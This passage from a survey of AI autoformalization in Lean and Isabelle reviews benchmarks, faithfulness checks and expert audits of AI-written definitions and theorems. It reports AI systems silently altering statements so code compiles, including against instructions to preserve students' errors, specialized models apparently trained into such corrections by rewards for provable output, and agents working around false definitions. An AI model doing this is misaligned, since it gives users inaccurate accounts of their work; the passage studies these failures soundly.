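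The most common error in GPT-4o's Wikipedia translations, affecting 23 of the 46, was to use a name that Isabelle did not recognize. One example was the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that one item beats another in a comparison. If the items have positive scores p and q, the first wins with probability p/(p + q). GPT-4o's version was essentially this:

```
theory test
imports Main
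begin

definition bradley_terry :: "real ⇒ real ⇒ real" where
  "bradley_terry p q = p / (p + q)"

end
```

Isabelle rejected the code because the library `Main` does not contain the real numbers. Importing a different library fixes that trivial mistake. The definition also fails to require positive scores, a more important omission that Isabelle would not detect. With scores of 3 and −1, the definition gives a probability of 3/2. An experienced author might leave the condition out on purpose and add it to each theorem instead, but every later author would then have to remember to do the same.

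When Zhang and colleagues supplied the right imports themselves, the number of accepted Wikipedia translations rose from 5 to 16. Errors from unrecognized names fell from 23 to 8, but syntax errors rose from 9 to 14 and type errors from 6 to 11. The researchers attribute these increases to fixing one error exposing another. With the imports still corrected, adding the relevant library definitions to the prompt reduced the number of accepted translations from 16 to 9, whether GPT-4o was required to use the definitions or could choose. GPT-4o evidently could not make good use of the formal definitions in its prompt.

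All three models date from 2024, so their low acceptance rates are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The Bradley–Terry example remains more relevant, because a newer model could always choose the right import and still leave out the condition on the scores.

### Statements that compile but are not faithful

More recent systems compile much more often, so researchers can ask how many of the compiled translations are wrong. *Beyond Compilation*, the source of the earlier example about a group of matrices, tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. A translation passed if it compiled in Lean and two language models, acting as judges, both found it faithful to the informal statement. In a random sample, this test agreed with the majority of human reviewers 91.5% of the time. Most of its errors were rejections of faithful translations.

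An AI agent that could use several tools, including Lean, had the largest gap between compiling and passing. Of its 198 translations that compiled, 131 passed. People reviewed all 67 that the judges rejected and confirmed errors in 54, so at least 27% of the agent's compiled translations were unfaithful.

Newer models did much better in the same paper. GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, approved 83% of the translations by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% of its own when it had a single attempt at each statement. It rejected 54 of the newer models' translations in total, and a further review attributed only 4 of these rejections to translation errors. Those 4 are about 1% of the two models' translations that compiled.

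The true error rate is probably somewhat higher, because the further review covered only the rejected translations and could not find errors that GPT-5.2 had missed. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the reviewers, so it assessed its own work, although the researchers had tested the review procedure against human decisions. Even so, the improvement is too large to dismiss, and the agent's 27% is out of date as a figure for AI translation in general.

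These tests treat each statement separately. A mistake in one statement affects only that statement, whereas a mistake in a definition affects everything that uses it.

### Whether later theorems can use a definition

Theory-scale formalization means formalizing a whole body of linked definitions and theorems, such as a textbook. *Definition Grounding in Theory-Level Auto-formalization* (Pan, Szegedy and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReuseBench, a benchmark that tests whether AI-written definitions can support such a project. It covers eight subjects, including Markov chains, error-correcting codes and the game theory of selfish behaviour. For each subject, the researchers chose 9 to 20 core definitions, mostly from textbooks, and about 50 later statements that depend on them. They sorted the statements into five layers, from basic properties to research results.

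An AI agent first writes all the definitions for a subject in Lean. A second agent, which always runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then uses them to state the later results, one layer at a time, without proving them. Sometimes it can state a result only by revising a definition, adding code to work around it or changing what the result means. The second agent reports each such case, and the statement counts against the definitions. For example, a definition that covered random walks only on finite graphs would work for the first few layers but fail at a theorem about a walk on an infinite grid.

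A set of definitions passes only if no later statement counts against it. Each of five models wrote 16 sets from the textbooks' own wording, two per subject, and another 16 from a cleaned-up version of the text.

| Model | Passed with textbook wording | Passed with cleaned wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
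| Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All models | 32 of 80 (40%) | 62 of 80 (77.5%) |

Even the best current models produced a fully usable set only half the time when they worked from a textbook. This is a strict standard, because one conflict among about 50 statements fails the whole set. In the sets based on textbook wording, 6% of the statements in the first layer and 11% to 15% in each later layer caused a conflict, so it would be wrong to conclude that 60% of the individual definitions were faulty. The success rate for whole sets still matters to someone building a library, since one bad definition can mean rewriting everything built on it.

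The failures were also concentrated in certain subjects. Three of the eight subjects each had no passes among their ten sets written from textbook wording, while 32 of 50 passed in the other five. All five models failed on the chapters for those three subjects, so the chapters are probably part of the problem.

The improvement with cleaned wording supports the same conclusion. Pan and colleagues separated each definition from any claims the book made about it, spelled out the conventions it relied on, and added edge cases and conditions the book had left out. Agents working from the original wording had also received the book's conventions, so much of the improvement probably came from the added cases and conditions. For example, an author may write "let G be a graph" knowing that G must have at least one edge, but the agent has to guess that condition.

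However, the researchers found some of the missing cases by looking ahead at the later statements, so the cleaned definitions contained hints about the statements used to test them. Someone formalizing a new theory cannot look ahead, because most of its theorems don't exist yet. The 77.5% is best understood as what the models can do when somebody has already worked out exactly what the definitions should cover.

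A definition can also fail on ReuseBench because it is awkward to use, even if it is faithful. It can pass despite being unfaithful if none of the later statements involves the case it gets wrong. The researchers checked 20 of the conflicts by hand and traced each to a defect or a poor design choice in the definitions, which could mean that the definitions were unfaithful or merely inconvenient.

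The last part of the experiment tested whether a judge model could predict which sets would fail. Of the 80 sets, 50 had passed, so a judge that approved everything would have been right 62% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 65% of the time when it saw only the definitions, and 85% when it also saw the basic properties, stated in Lean but unproved. Adding more advanced statements did not improve its accuracy further. Stating the basic properties and running the judge cost about 11% as much as writing the definitions.

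The improvement makes sense because stating a property requires using the definition, and a missing condition is easier to notice in use. But the improvement may be partly an artefact. GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge, and it also wrote the later statements and reported the conflicts that decided which sets passed, so it may have been good at predicting its own behaviour.

### How a bad definition spreads

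Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* how errors arose when AI agents formalized nearly all the technical content of a textbook by the logician Jean Gallier. The agents, which mainly used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, wrote most of the 85,000 lines of Lean. Human experts spent about six person-months on the project, worked through more than 600 issues and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. The researchers don't give separate figures for the different kinds of error.

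One kind of error came from overlooked standing assumptions. A textbook author may write "in the rest of this section, we assume that ..." and never repeat the assumption. Agents that relied on the text near a definition often missed such a sentence. Lean accepted the resulting statements, and the error became apparent only when a later theorem turned out to be impossible to prove.

Another kind of error was vacuous formalization, in which a statement was so loose that unintended objects satisfied it, and later lemmas became very easy to prove. This is harder to notice than a lost assumption because people rarely investigate a proof that works. If every proof in a project goes through quickly, the definitions may be excellent or nearly empty.

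The most instructive example is a rule for reasoning about "every". To prove that everything has some property, mathematicians often take an arbitrary object y and prove that y has it. The argument is valid only if they have not assumed anything special about y. Logicians call this requirement the eigenvariable condition, and a formal version of the rule has to include it. Otherwise someone could apply the rule to the valid inference "y is even, therefore y is even" and get "y is even, therefore everything is even".

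The condition comes at the end of a long definition in Gallier's book, and the agent left it out. Lean accepted the result because a definition of a proof system is only a list of permitted steps, and the list can be well-formed even if it permits bad reasoning. The automatic checks that the researchers had added also missed the mistake. Later, an agent trying to prove a theorem about the system repeatedly got stuck on the cases involving this rule and couldn't tell whether the proof was difficult or the definition was wrong. A human expert eventually traced the problem to the missing condition.

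Feng and colleagues found that an agent that inherited a false statement tended to work around it, because that took less effort than rewriting it properly. The workaround produced another slightly unfaithful statement, which the next agent accepted and built on. Correcting the original error then meant undoing the whole chain. A failed proof is useful evidence about a definition only if whoever is writing the proof is willing to consider that the definition is wrong.

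### Corrections made to satisfy the compiler

AI systems also make silent corrections, translating a wrong informal statement into a correct formal one without saying so. ChatGPT did this with the wrongly factored polynomial described earlier. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) counted such cases in a university linear algebra course. Their system, also called LeanSide, translates each step of a student's written proof into Lean, checks it and reports the result in ordinary language.

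Experts assessed every step of 137 proofs from sessions with 23 students. LeanSide mistranslated 18 of the 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of the 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). It was therefore roughly ten times as likely to change the meaning of an incorrect step, where a student most needs an accurate translation.

In 12 cases, the cause was the need to produce code that compiled. For example, a student might multiply a 3×2 matrix A by a 3×4 matrix B, forgetting to transpose A (swap its rows and columns) first. The product is undefined without the transpose, and because a matrix's size is part of its type in Lean, a literal translation does not compile. LeanSide has a language model revise its code until it compiles, and adding the missing transpose is the easiest revision. The model did this despite instructions to preserve the student's mistakes.

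Guo and colleagues studied proof steps, and nobody has published a similar count for definitions. But many autoformalization systems use the same cycle. *Beyond Compilation* tested its agent with every combination of three tools and found that feedback from Lean accounted for most of the increase in compiled statements. Nearly half of that increase consisted of statements that failed the faithfulness test. The feedback was still useful because the rest passed, but it made the compilation rate a less reliable sign of quality.

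### Whether definitions are the main difficulty

In *FormalMATH*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used AI models to translate thousands of competition and undergraduate problems into Lean, then classified the translation errors. Mistakes in the conditions of a problem made up 83.3% of the errors, and mistakes in definitions only 3.3%. These results seem to contradict Pan and colleagues, who call writing good definitions one of the key points at which current systems fail.

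Most of these problems are about numbers, polynomials, sets and other things that Mathlib already defines, so the models rarely had to write a definition and had few opportunities to get one wrong. The table also labels its definition category "no mathematical meaning", which would not cover a meaningful definition of the wrong concept.

The line between the two categories is also blurry. One of the paper's examples of a definition error is a translation that uses natural numbers where the problem specified positive integers. This allows 0, as definition D4 of a congruent number did, and could equally be called a missing condition. The missing eigenvariable condition was also inside a definition. If AI models tend to omit conditions when they translate problems, they probably do so when they write definitions too. The 83.3% figure is therefore some reason to worry about definitions.

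Another of the paper's examples shows how much can go wrong when nobody writes a new definition at all. The problem says that 1/2015 equals a/5 + b/13 + c/31 for whole numbers a, b and c, with a from 0 to 4 and b from 0 to 12. It asks for a + b, and the answer is 14. The AI translation, slightly rearranged, was:

```
theorem sum_ab (a b c : ℤ)
    (h : 1 / 2015 = a / 5 + b / 13 + c / 31)
    (ha : 0 ≤ a ∧ a < 5)
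    (hb : 0 ≤ b ∧ b < 13)
    (hc : 0 ≤ c ∧ c < 31) :
    a + b = 14 := by sorry
```

Yu and colleagues list this as an example of a redundant condition, because the problem does not restrict c to the range from 0 to 30. But the condition excludes the only solution, which is a = 2, b = 12 and c = −41. If the divisions were exact, no numbers would satisfy all the hypotheses, and the theorem would be vacuous.

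But Lean's whole-number division rounds down, so all four fractions become 0. The equation reduces to 0 = 0, which is true for every permitted choice of `a`, `b` and `c`. The theorem is therefore false, because it requires a + b = 14 even when both are 0. Mathlib's definition of whole-number division is fine, but it was the wrong one for this problem.

Feng and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between definitions and theorems. They turned their finished formalization into a test with 327 items from the textbook, gave it to 17 models, and scored every item with the same program, which compared the model's answer with the reference version. Definitions were among the easier items, and theorems and examples were harder. The best models scored only 20.3% overall, but this understates their ability because the program can reject a correct answer that is written differently.

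This result counts against the idea that definitions are always the hardest part, but the models had a lot of help. They received the earlier definitions that each item depended on and a template that fixed the names and general form of the answer. Someone writing a theory from scratch has to make those choices too. When the models had to formalize a whole subsection at once, about three items on average, every model scored below 10%. Items that relied on a figure or informal notation were the hardest, while short items that introduced a named object were relatively easy.

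These results suggest that current models can usually formalize a definition if someone has stated it completely and provided the concepts it depends on. They do much worse when they have to write a new definition from text that leaves some of its conditions unstated, as textbooks often do. Researchers could test this by hiding Mathlib's definitions of some concepts, having models write their own from a textbook, and trying to prove that the two versions are equivalent. This would measure faithfulness more directly than checking whether later theorems can use the models' definitions.

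## How well automatic checks detect an unfaithful definition

An expert can read a few dozen AI-written definitions but not tens of thousands, so developers increasingly rely on automatic checks. Some checks use Lean to prove or refute further statements, and others ask a language model to compare the formal text with the informal one. Both kinds find errors that compiling misses. But most published error rates are for theorem statements, so how well the checks work on definitions must partly be inferred.

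### Equivalence with a trusted definition

If a library already contains a correct definition, Lean can compare a new one with it. Suppose D1 is the trusted definition of a congruent number and `D` is the candidate. The author tries to prove `∀ n, D n ↔ D1 n`, which means that the two agree on every natural number. D2, D3 and D4 would all fail this test. D2, for example, accepts 1, which Fermat proved is not congruent. A proof shows that the candidate is exactly as faithful as the trusted definition. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because some equivalent definitions are very hard to prove equivalent.

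Theorem statements need more care because any two theorems F and G pass the natural test for equivalence, which is whether Lean can prove both F → G and G → F. For example, one can prove that 2 + 2 = 4 implies that there are infinitely many primes by ignoring the hypothesis and proving that there are infinitely many primes. BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence), a method that Liu, Zheng and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, also looks for a proof in both directions but allows only a restricted set of proof steps, which makes it hard to prove the second statement without using the first. Definitions of properties mostly avoid this problem, since agreeing on every input is a much stronger condition than both being true.

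Comparing a definition with a trusted reference works only if someone already has a correct one. Mathlib, for example, had no counterpart for the roughly 500 definitions in the project on quaternionic Kähler manifolds. A second AI system could write its own version of each, but a proof that the two versions agree would not reveal a condition that both had left out. Trusted references are also sometimes wrong.

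### Comparing consequences

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, replace the reference with a set of test statements called probes. A language model reads the informal statement, writes the probes, and predicts how each should relate to a faithful translation. Another model translates the probes into Lean. For a candidate F and a probe P, Lean then spends up to 30 seconds on each proof attempt:

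- F → P, which shows that F is strong enough to imply P. A candidate that is too weak will fail to imply something it should.
- P → F, which shows that P is enough to prove F. A candidate that is too strong will not follow from something that should be sufficient.

In Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting, the pattern of successes and failures is the candidate's fingerprint. The candidate's score is the weighted share of probes that behave as predicted. The method accepts candidates that score at least 0.93, rejects those below 0.78, and sends the rest to a person. To get useful probes, the software first introduces an error into the informal statement, for instance by dropping a hypothesis, then asks the model for probes that would distinguish the original from the altered version.

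Mohammad and Sheikh's main example is the extreme value theorem, which they state as "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded. Here are their three Lean versions, slightly rearranged:

```
variable {K : Set ℝ} {f : ℝ → ℝ}

theorem A (hK : IsCompact K) (hf : ContinuousOn f K)
    (hne : K.Nonempty) : ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := sorry

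theorem B (hK : IsCompact K) (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := sorry

theorem C (hK : IsCompact K) (hf : ContinuousOn f K)
    (hne : K.Nonempty) : ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x := sorry
```

All three versions compile, but only Version A is the intended theorem. Version B does not require the set to be non-empty, and it is false because the empty set is compact but has no point where a function could reach a maximum. Version C swaps "there is an x" and "for every y", so it means only that for each y there is some x where the function is at least as large as it is at y. This is always true, because x can equal y.

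The English sentence doesn't require a non-empty set either, so B is the more literal translation. Mohammad and Sheikh count a translation as faithful if competent mathematicians would accept it, which allows for unwritten assumptions. That is sensible, but it means the model writing the probes has to account for those assumptions too.

A probe about the empty set exposes B. Version C is harder to detect because A and C are both theorems, and any two theorems imply each other. Any probe that follows from A also follows from C, since a prover can prove A from scratch and then derive the probe from it. The paper's formal definition treats provably equivalent statements as interchangeable, so it counts C as faithful. Only the 30-second limit can separate A from C, and even a quick search might find the extreme value theorem, since it is already in Mathlib. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger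 provers to remove most of the method's false alarms. They may be right, but a strong enough prover would also make A and C indistinguishable.

The method should work better for definitions, because a probe can be a claim about the defined property, such as "5 is congruent", whose truth depends on the definition. Similarly, the judge in ReuseBench became much more accurate after seeing basic properties stated in Lean.

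To measure accuracy, Mohammad and Sheikh built a benchmark of statements from six areas of mathematics and altered many of the Lean versions by fixed rules. They set most of the checks to reject about 3% of the faithful statements to make the detection rates comparable.

| Check | Unfaithful statements detected |
|---|---|
| Whether the code compiles | 11.4% |
| Overlap in wording with a reference | 30.1% |
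| Whether Lean can prove the statement | 41.2% |
| Translation back into ordinary language | 58.9% |
| Judge model | 63.3% |
| Fingerprinting with general probes | 83.2% |
| Fingerprinting with targeted probes | 89.6% |

The benchmark gives the targeted probes an advantage, because its errors were made with the same kinds of alteration as the spoiled statements used to write the probes. In a fairer test, two experts independently labelled 384 translations by an AI system. They agreed with each other at 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with the experts was 0.77 for fingerprinting and 0.58 for a judge model, so fingerprinting still did better than the judge when the errors had not been planted.

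The method did worst on statements that use the wrong type of object, detecting 66% of them. Mohammad and Sheikh prove that if each probe has a chance α of exposing an error, and Lean never runs out of time, the chance that k independent probes all miss it is at most (1 − α)ᵏ. They estimate α at 0.31 for type errors, so eight probes should miss at most about 5% of them, but the method missed 34% with a budget of 32 probes per statement. Timeouts probably explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that 0.31 is an average over errors that nearly any probe exposes and errors that hardly any probe exposes, and more probes of the same kind won't help much with the second group.

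Mohammad and Sheikh also describe an error that the method missed. The informal statement was that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. (A homomorphism is a map that respects the operation. Its kernel is trivial if only the identity maps to the identity, and it is injective if no two elements map to the same element.) The translation used monoids, which are like groups except that elements need not have inverses. If the first group becomes a monoid, the statement is false. For example, map the natural numbers under addition to {0, 1}, where the operation is to take the larger number, by sending 0 to 0 and every other number to 1. Only 0 goes to 0, yet 1 and 2 both go to 1. A probe about this map would have exposed the error, but the model did not write one. Mohammad and Sheikh, however, treat the error as a difference in convention that checking provability cannot reveal.

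All this evidence comes from a workshop paper by the method's own developers and needs independent replication. Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It says the benchmark has 2,183 pairs, but the categories in its table sum to 2,132. The abstract gives the 41.2% as the figure for compiling, but the results table gives 11.4%. The paper also reports that 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level analysis were unfaithful in a pilot study, but the later section it cites for the pilot describes the benchmark instead. The 19% is plausible for one unnamed system but does not establish a general error rate.

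### Judge models

The most common check is a judge model, which in its simplest form reads both texts and gives a verdict. A rubric makes it score separate aspects. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use one in a system that looks for the first wrong step in a written proof. The system translates suspicious steps into Lean, and uses Lean's result only if the translation scores well enough on this formula:

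faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × overall impression

Each part is between 0 and 1, and the premise score is the average over all the premises. If a translation omits one of four premises and is otherwise perfect, its premise score is 0.75. If the judge's overall impression stays at 1, the result is √0.75, or about 0.87, which seems high for a statement that may now be false. Wang and colleagues partly guard against this by also setting minimum scores for the most important components.

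With GPT-5.4, the system found the exact first error, or correctly reported that there was none, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad-style problems. When Wang and colleagues relaxed the faithfulness thresholds, the figure fell to 70.9%, slightly below the 72.3% that GPT-5.4 achieved on its own without Lean. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, lost only about three points and still did much better than it had alone. The faithfulness filter clearly helped GPT-5.4, but this experiment does not show how many unfaithful translations it let through.

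A model can also translate the formal text back into ordinary language, and the result can then be compared with the original. In Mohammad and Sheikh's benchmark, this was slightly less accurate than asking a judge directly. The method relies on the model to report what the code means instead of what its names suggest. If D3 is named `Congruent`, a model that doesn't look up the definition will write "congruent" and hide the error again. Similarly, translating Lean's `2 * n / a` as "2n/a" loses the default value.

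### Linking each phrase to its formal counterpart

A single verdict doesn't show whether a judge has examined the whole definition. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a stricter test called align-then-label. The judge receives the informal and formal statements, the definitions and conventions that each relies on, and any unstated assumptions. It must link every meaningful part of the informal text to the matching part of the Lean code, or mark it as having no counterpart, and then label each link as faithful or unfaithful. If any link is unfaithful, the whole translation is judged unfaithful.

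Four graduate-level experts spent about eight person-months linking 460 pairs of texts by hand. They produced 4,982 links, 750 of them unfaithful. A second expert then reviewed each pair. The finished links overlapped with the first versions by 81.9%, so the experts revised a fair amount of the work. This overlap does not measure how often two experts would agree independently, because the reviewer started from the first expert's links.

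GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at finding defects. Its overall verdicts were 93.1% accurate, taking the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful items. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful items, and in only 4.5% of those with more than one defect. On items with exactly two defects, it found just one of them 68% of the time. If it had found each defect independently, at the same overall rate, that figure would have been 48%. The model may tend to stop checking after it finds one defect.

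For someone repairing a definition, this matters more than the 93.1%, because they can fix the defect the judge found and rerun the judge, but it will probably miss many of the remaining defects again. Averaged over the eight models, nearly two-thirds of the defects went undetected in all three runs. In most cases the model had not linked the relevant passages, so it never compared them. Defects that depended on the surrounding text were particularly hard to detect. GPT-6 Astra failed to link 68.6% of them, even though the relevant text was in its input. These defects are lost standing assumptions, which also caused trouble when AI agents formalized whole textbooks.

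Feng and colleagues also tested whether models can detect when there is too little information to judge a translation. They removed the informal context and assumptions from 146 items. This left 61 decidable and made 85 undecidable, because their statements now had reasonable readings that led to different verdicts. For example, a linear algebra textbook may say early on that its vector spaces are over either the real or the complex numbers. If a later theorem mentions only "V", a translation that covers only complex vector spaces is too narrow, but nobody could know that from the theorem alone.

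GPT-6 Astra recognized 28.2% of the undecidable items as undecidable, but called 46.3% unfaithful and 25.5% faithful. For each undecidable item, the researchers also supplied one context that made the translation faithful and another that made it unfaithful. The model judged both correctly 96.9% of the time, so its understanding of the mathematics was not the problem. Without the context, it usually adopted one reading and gave a definite verdict. A judge that does this will approve a translation whenever its reading matches the translator's, even if the author meant something else.

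### Testing true and false claims

Another check is to try to refute the translation in Lean. If a claim is known to be true and Lean proves the negation of its formal version, the translation is wrong. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test that needs no reference translations. The test checks for silent corrections and for the opposite error, error induction, in which a valid claim becomes a false formal statement. In the remaining cases, called semantic drift, the meaning changes but a valid claim stays true or an invalid one stays false.

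One would test a definition with claims about the notion it defines. Under D3, Lean can refute the true claim that 5 is congruent, which is error induction. Under D2, Lean can prove the false claim that 1 is congruent, which has the same effect as a silent correction. True claims of the form "n is congruent" would never expose D2, because they all hold under D2 too.

Lean cannot detect semantic drift this way. Cornish and colleagues describe a translator that turns every valid claim into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1. It would get a perfect score even though it discards everything the author wrote. Version C of the extreme value theorem would also pass, since it replaces one true theorem with another. So proving an invalid claim or refuting a valid one is strong evidence of an error, but a translation that passes may still be unfaithful. The prover may also run out of time, which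 can hide an error but not create one.

Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as correct, and had GPT-5.2 alter each step to make it invalid. Three judge models considered 97.8% of the alterations successful. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5.2's assessment in 95.9% of a sample of 219. Eight AI systems then translated both versions of each step, and a separate prover tried to prove or refute each translation.

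The four models specially trained for autoformalization often made silent corrections. Goedel, which preserved valid steps best, had the highest rate of these corrections on the three harder sets of problems. In another example, a model called Kimina was given a valid step that began with 3ˣ = 5 and contained the number 45, and it correctly made x a real number. When the researchers changed 45 to 51, Kimina made x a natural number instead. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem became vacuous and Lean could prove the wrong answer. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made fewer silent corrections. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the specialized models learned to make them from training that rewarded provable output.

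A direct way to catch silent corrections is to alter a passage and check whether the translation keeps the change. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, changed a number or symbol, or removed the justification for a step, in 2,637 theorems and proofs. If a proof moved from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, they might change 14 to 16 and check which number appeared in the Lean version. All seven systems they tested often restored the original. This check works even if the output doesn't compile, but it detects only failures to copy a known change, so it can't show whether the translation of an unaltered definition is right.

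### What follows from imperfect checks

Many systems combine several checks and have a model revise its translation until all of them pass. One would expect an extra check to make the final result more reliable, but it can do the opposite. If the new check wrongly rejects a correct translation, the model has to revise it, and a later, incorrect version may pass. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* puts limits on this effect. Let w be the share of problems for which the system returns a wrong translation that has passed every check, and c the share for which it returns a correct one. Suppose the new check rejects a fraction f of the correct translations and misses a fraction m of the wrong ones. Then the new share of wrong translations, w′, satisfies

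m × w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c × f

If 10% of results are wrong translations and 80% are correct ones, a check that misses 40% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the correct ones will leave between 4% and 14% of results wrong. The upper limit assumes that every rejected translation, whether correct or wrong, leads to a wrong one. A check that never rejects a correct translation cannot increase the share of wrong results.

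"Without gold standards" means that nobody has to write a correct formalization for comparison. The theory still requires f and m, which people can measure only by judging a sample of translations. It also assumes that adding a check does not change which revisions the model proposes, but in practice the check's feedback does change them. The theory provides a way to work out the consequences of known error rates and to decide which check is worth improving.

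Those error rates vary widely. A GPT-5.4-mini judge that compared statements with their sources missed 9.8% of unfaithful statements for competition problems but 73.3% for ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics. The researchers labelled only 25 outputs from each collection and reweighted them to represent the whole, so the exact percentages are very uncertain. Without reweighting, the judge missed 46% of the errors in the ProofNet sample. Even so, a judge's accuracy on competition problems is a poor predictor of its accuracy on more advanced material, where definitions matter more.

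### Whether judges make independent errors

Two checks are much better than one only if they miss different errors. If two judges each miss 30% of errors independently, together they miss only 9%. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, a judge that looked for omitted claims missed 92% of the unfaithful outputs that the statement judge had missed. If the first judge missed 30% of errors, the two together would then miss nearly 28% instead of 9%. GPT-5.4-mini was used for both judges, which may explain some of the overlap. But the judges also had different tasks, and a judge looking for omissions would not be expected to flag a claim that is present but wrong.

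Running the same judge several times helps little, because it usually makes the same errors each time. In the same experiments, repeated verdicts on statements differed from the majority of five in at most 2.9% of cases.

There is some evidence that a model's review of its own work is unreliable. While preparing FaithformBench, Cornish and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the steps into those that could be checked and those that only introduced notation, then review the result. It found no mistakes, but people who checked 200 steps agreed with its sorting in 95.5% of cases. The errors did little harm, mostly because GPT-5.2 had been too cautious, but its review was not evidence that the sorting was correct.

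The results for translation are less clear. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the translations and was also the final judge of their faithfulness. It missed 72.1% of the unfaithful outputs in ProofNet, almost the same share as the statement judge, a model from another company. It did better than that judge on competition problems and worse on everyday reasoning. The samples are too small, and the judges' instructions too different, to show whether a model is especially likely to miss its own mistakes. A proper test would give several judges the same expert-labelled translations from several models, then compare how often each judge misses its own errors and those of other models.

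A judge can also share the translator's assumptions without sharing its training. In one problem about everyday reasoning, the translator, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to fill a gap in an explanation and added the premise that x is human. The premise was plausible but not in the source. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, accepted it, so using models from different companies did not prevent the error.

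## What expert readers found wrong in formalizations that compile

A person who reads a formalization can notice errors that nobody wrote a test for. In 2026, several experts reviewed compiled Lean code or audited whole collections of it, and they found many faults. Some judged whether other mathematicians could build on the code, while others looked for statements that mean the wrong thing, and a formalization can fail one of these standards but meet the other.

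### Definitions that are hard to reuse

Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, describe the most detailed of these reviews. They had an AI agent, Claude Code, formalize a theorem by Alexander Grothendieck about cohomology groups. These groups, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, roughly record how information about small parts of a space fits together into information about the whole. Grothendieck proved that for a large class of spaces, every group numbered above the space's dimension is zero.

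Ilin and Nugent wrote the statement of the theorem in Lean themselves and gave the agent a textbook proof to follow. The statement uses only definitions already in Mathlib, so the agent could not make the theorem trivial by defining one of its terms conveniently. The agent completed a proof of about 5,000 lines in nine days. One of the two authors, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing it as library code. Claude and OpenAI's Codex worked through the resulting checklist for about two weeks, and the same expert reviewed the new version.

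Ilin and Nugent call it remarkable that the proof had the structure the reviewer expected. The definitions were the weakest part. The agent had written 62 of its own, and the reviewer thought only one was done properly. That definition takes a construction Mathlib already had for open sets and extends it to closed sets.

Many of the other 61 served no purpose. One was roughly this, under a made-up name:

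```
def BelowDim (X : TopCat) (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  n < topologicalKrullDim X
```

`BelowDim X n` means that `n` is less than the dimension of `X`, which anyone can write directly. The extra name does some harm, because Lean's simplification tactic depends on how a goal is written. The tactic may not treat `BelowDim X n` as an inequality, in which case it won't apply its lemmas about inequalities.

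Other definitions were too narrow. The agent needed to define a finitely generated part of a sheaf, a structure that assigns data to each region of a space. It did so only for sheaves of abelian groups, which was all its proof required, although the same idea makes sense for sheaves of rings. Someone who needed the version for rings would have to write a new definition, work out how it relates to the old one and transfer every theorem to it. Ilin and Nugent point out that this can be harder than starting again.

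None of these complaints is that a definition expresses the wrong concept. `BelowDim` is as faithful as the inequality it abbreviates, and a definition limited to abelian groups can be correct for all of them. The closest to an unfaithful definition was `sheafH_filtered_colimit_h1_sectionsFunctor`. Its name refers to cohomology and to a way of building an object out of a system of others, but the definition involves neither and duplicates one already in Mathlib. The name would mislead a reader who trusted it, but it could not change the meaning of the main theorem, whose statement uses none of the agent's definitions.

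Citing 1 in 62 as a measure of faithfulness would therefore be a mistake. The figure is one reviewer's opinion of one project, judged by the standards of a carefully curated library, and the reviewer knew that an AI agent had written the code. Ilin and Nugent accept that code like this could still be useful in a large repository that AI agents search for facts.

The second review shows which criticisms the agents could act on. They did well when the reviewer asked for a specific change. In the first version, the agent had sometimes set out to prove that x = y, noticed that its proof needed only "if x = 0, then y = 0", and proved only that. The agents replaced these special cases with the general statements, even when this meant rewriting a lot of code. But when the reviewer asked them to look for similar improvements on their own, they made only a few artificial changes.

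The definitions did not noticeably improve. The reviewer had also asked for a set of basic facts about cohomology, so that later proofs would not have to keep unpacking its definition. The agents added a fact whenever a proof needed one, and the file grew to almost 800 lines. This made later proofs cleaner, but a person designing the file would have looked for a few general properties instead.

Ilin and Nugent attribute the success of some requests to their clear end point. An agent can tell when it has removed an assumption from a theorem. But whether a definition is good depends on theorems that nobody has written yet, and compiling the current proof gives no information about those.

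### Five faulty translations that passed a mechanical test

Porto, whose project produced the definition that makes every number congruent, explains how it came about. The project's software, AViD Journal, takes a mathematics paper, translates its theorems into Lean and tries to judge whether they are new. It first has to decide whether each translation succeeded. Porto began by accepting any file that compiled, and tightened the criterion as bad translations got through:

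1. In the first run, all five files were empty. An empty file contains no errors, so it compiles. Porto then required at least one substantive declaration, such as a definition or a theorem.
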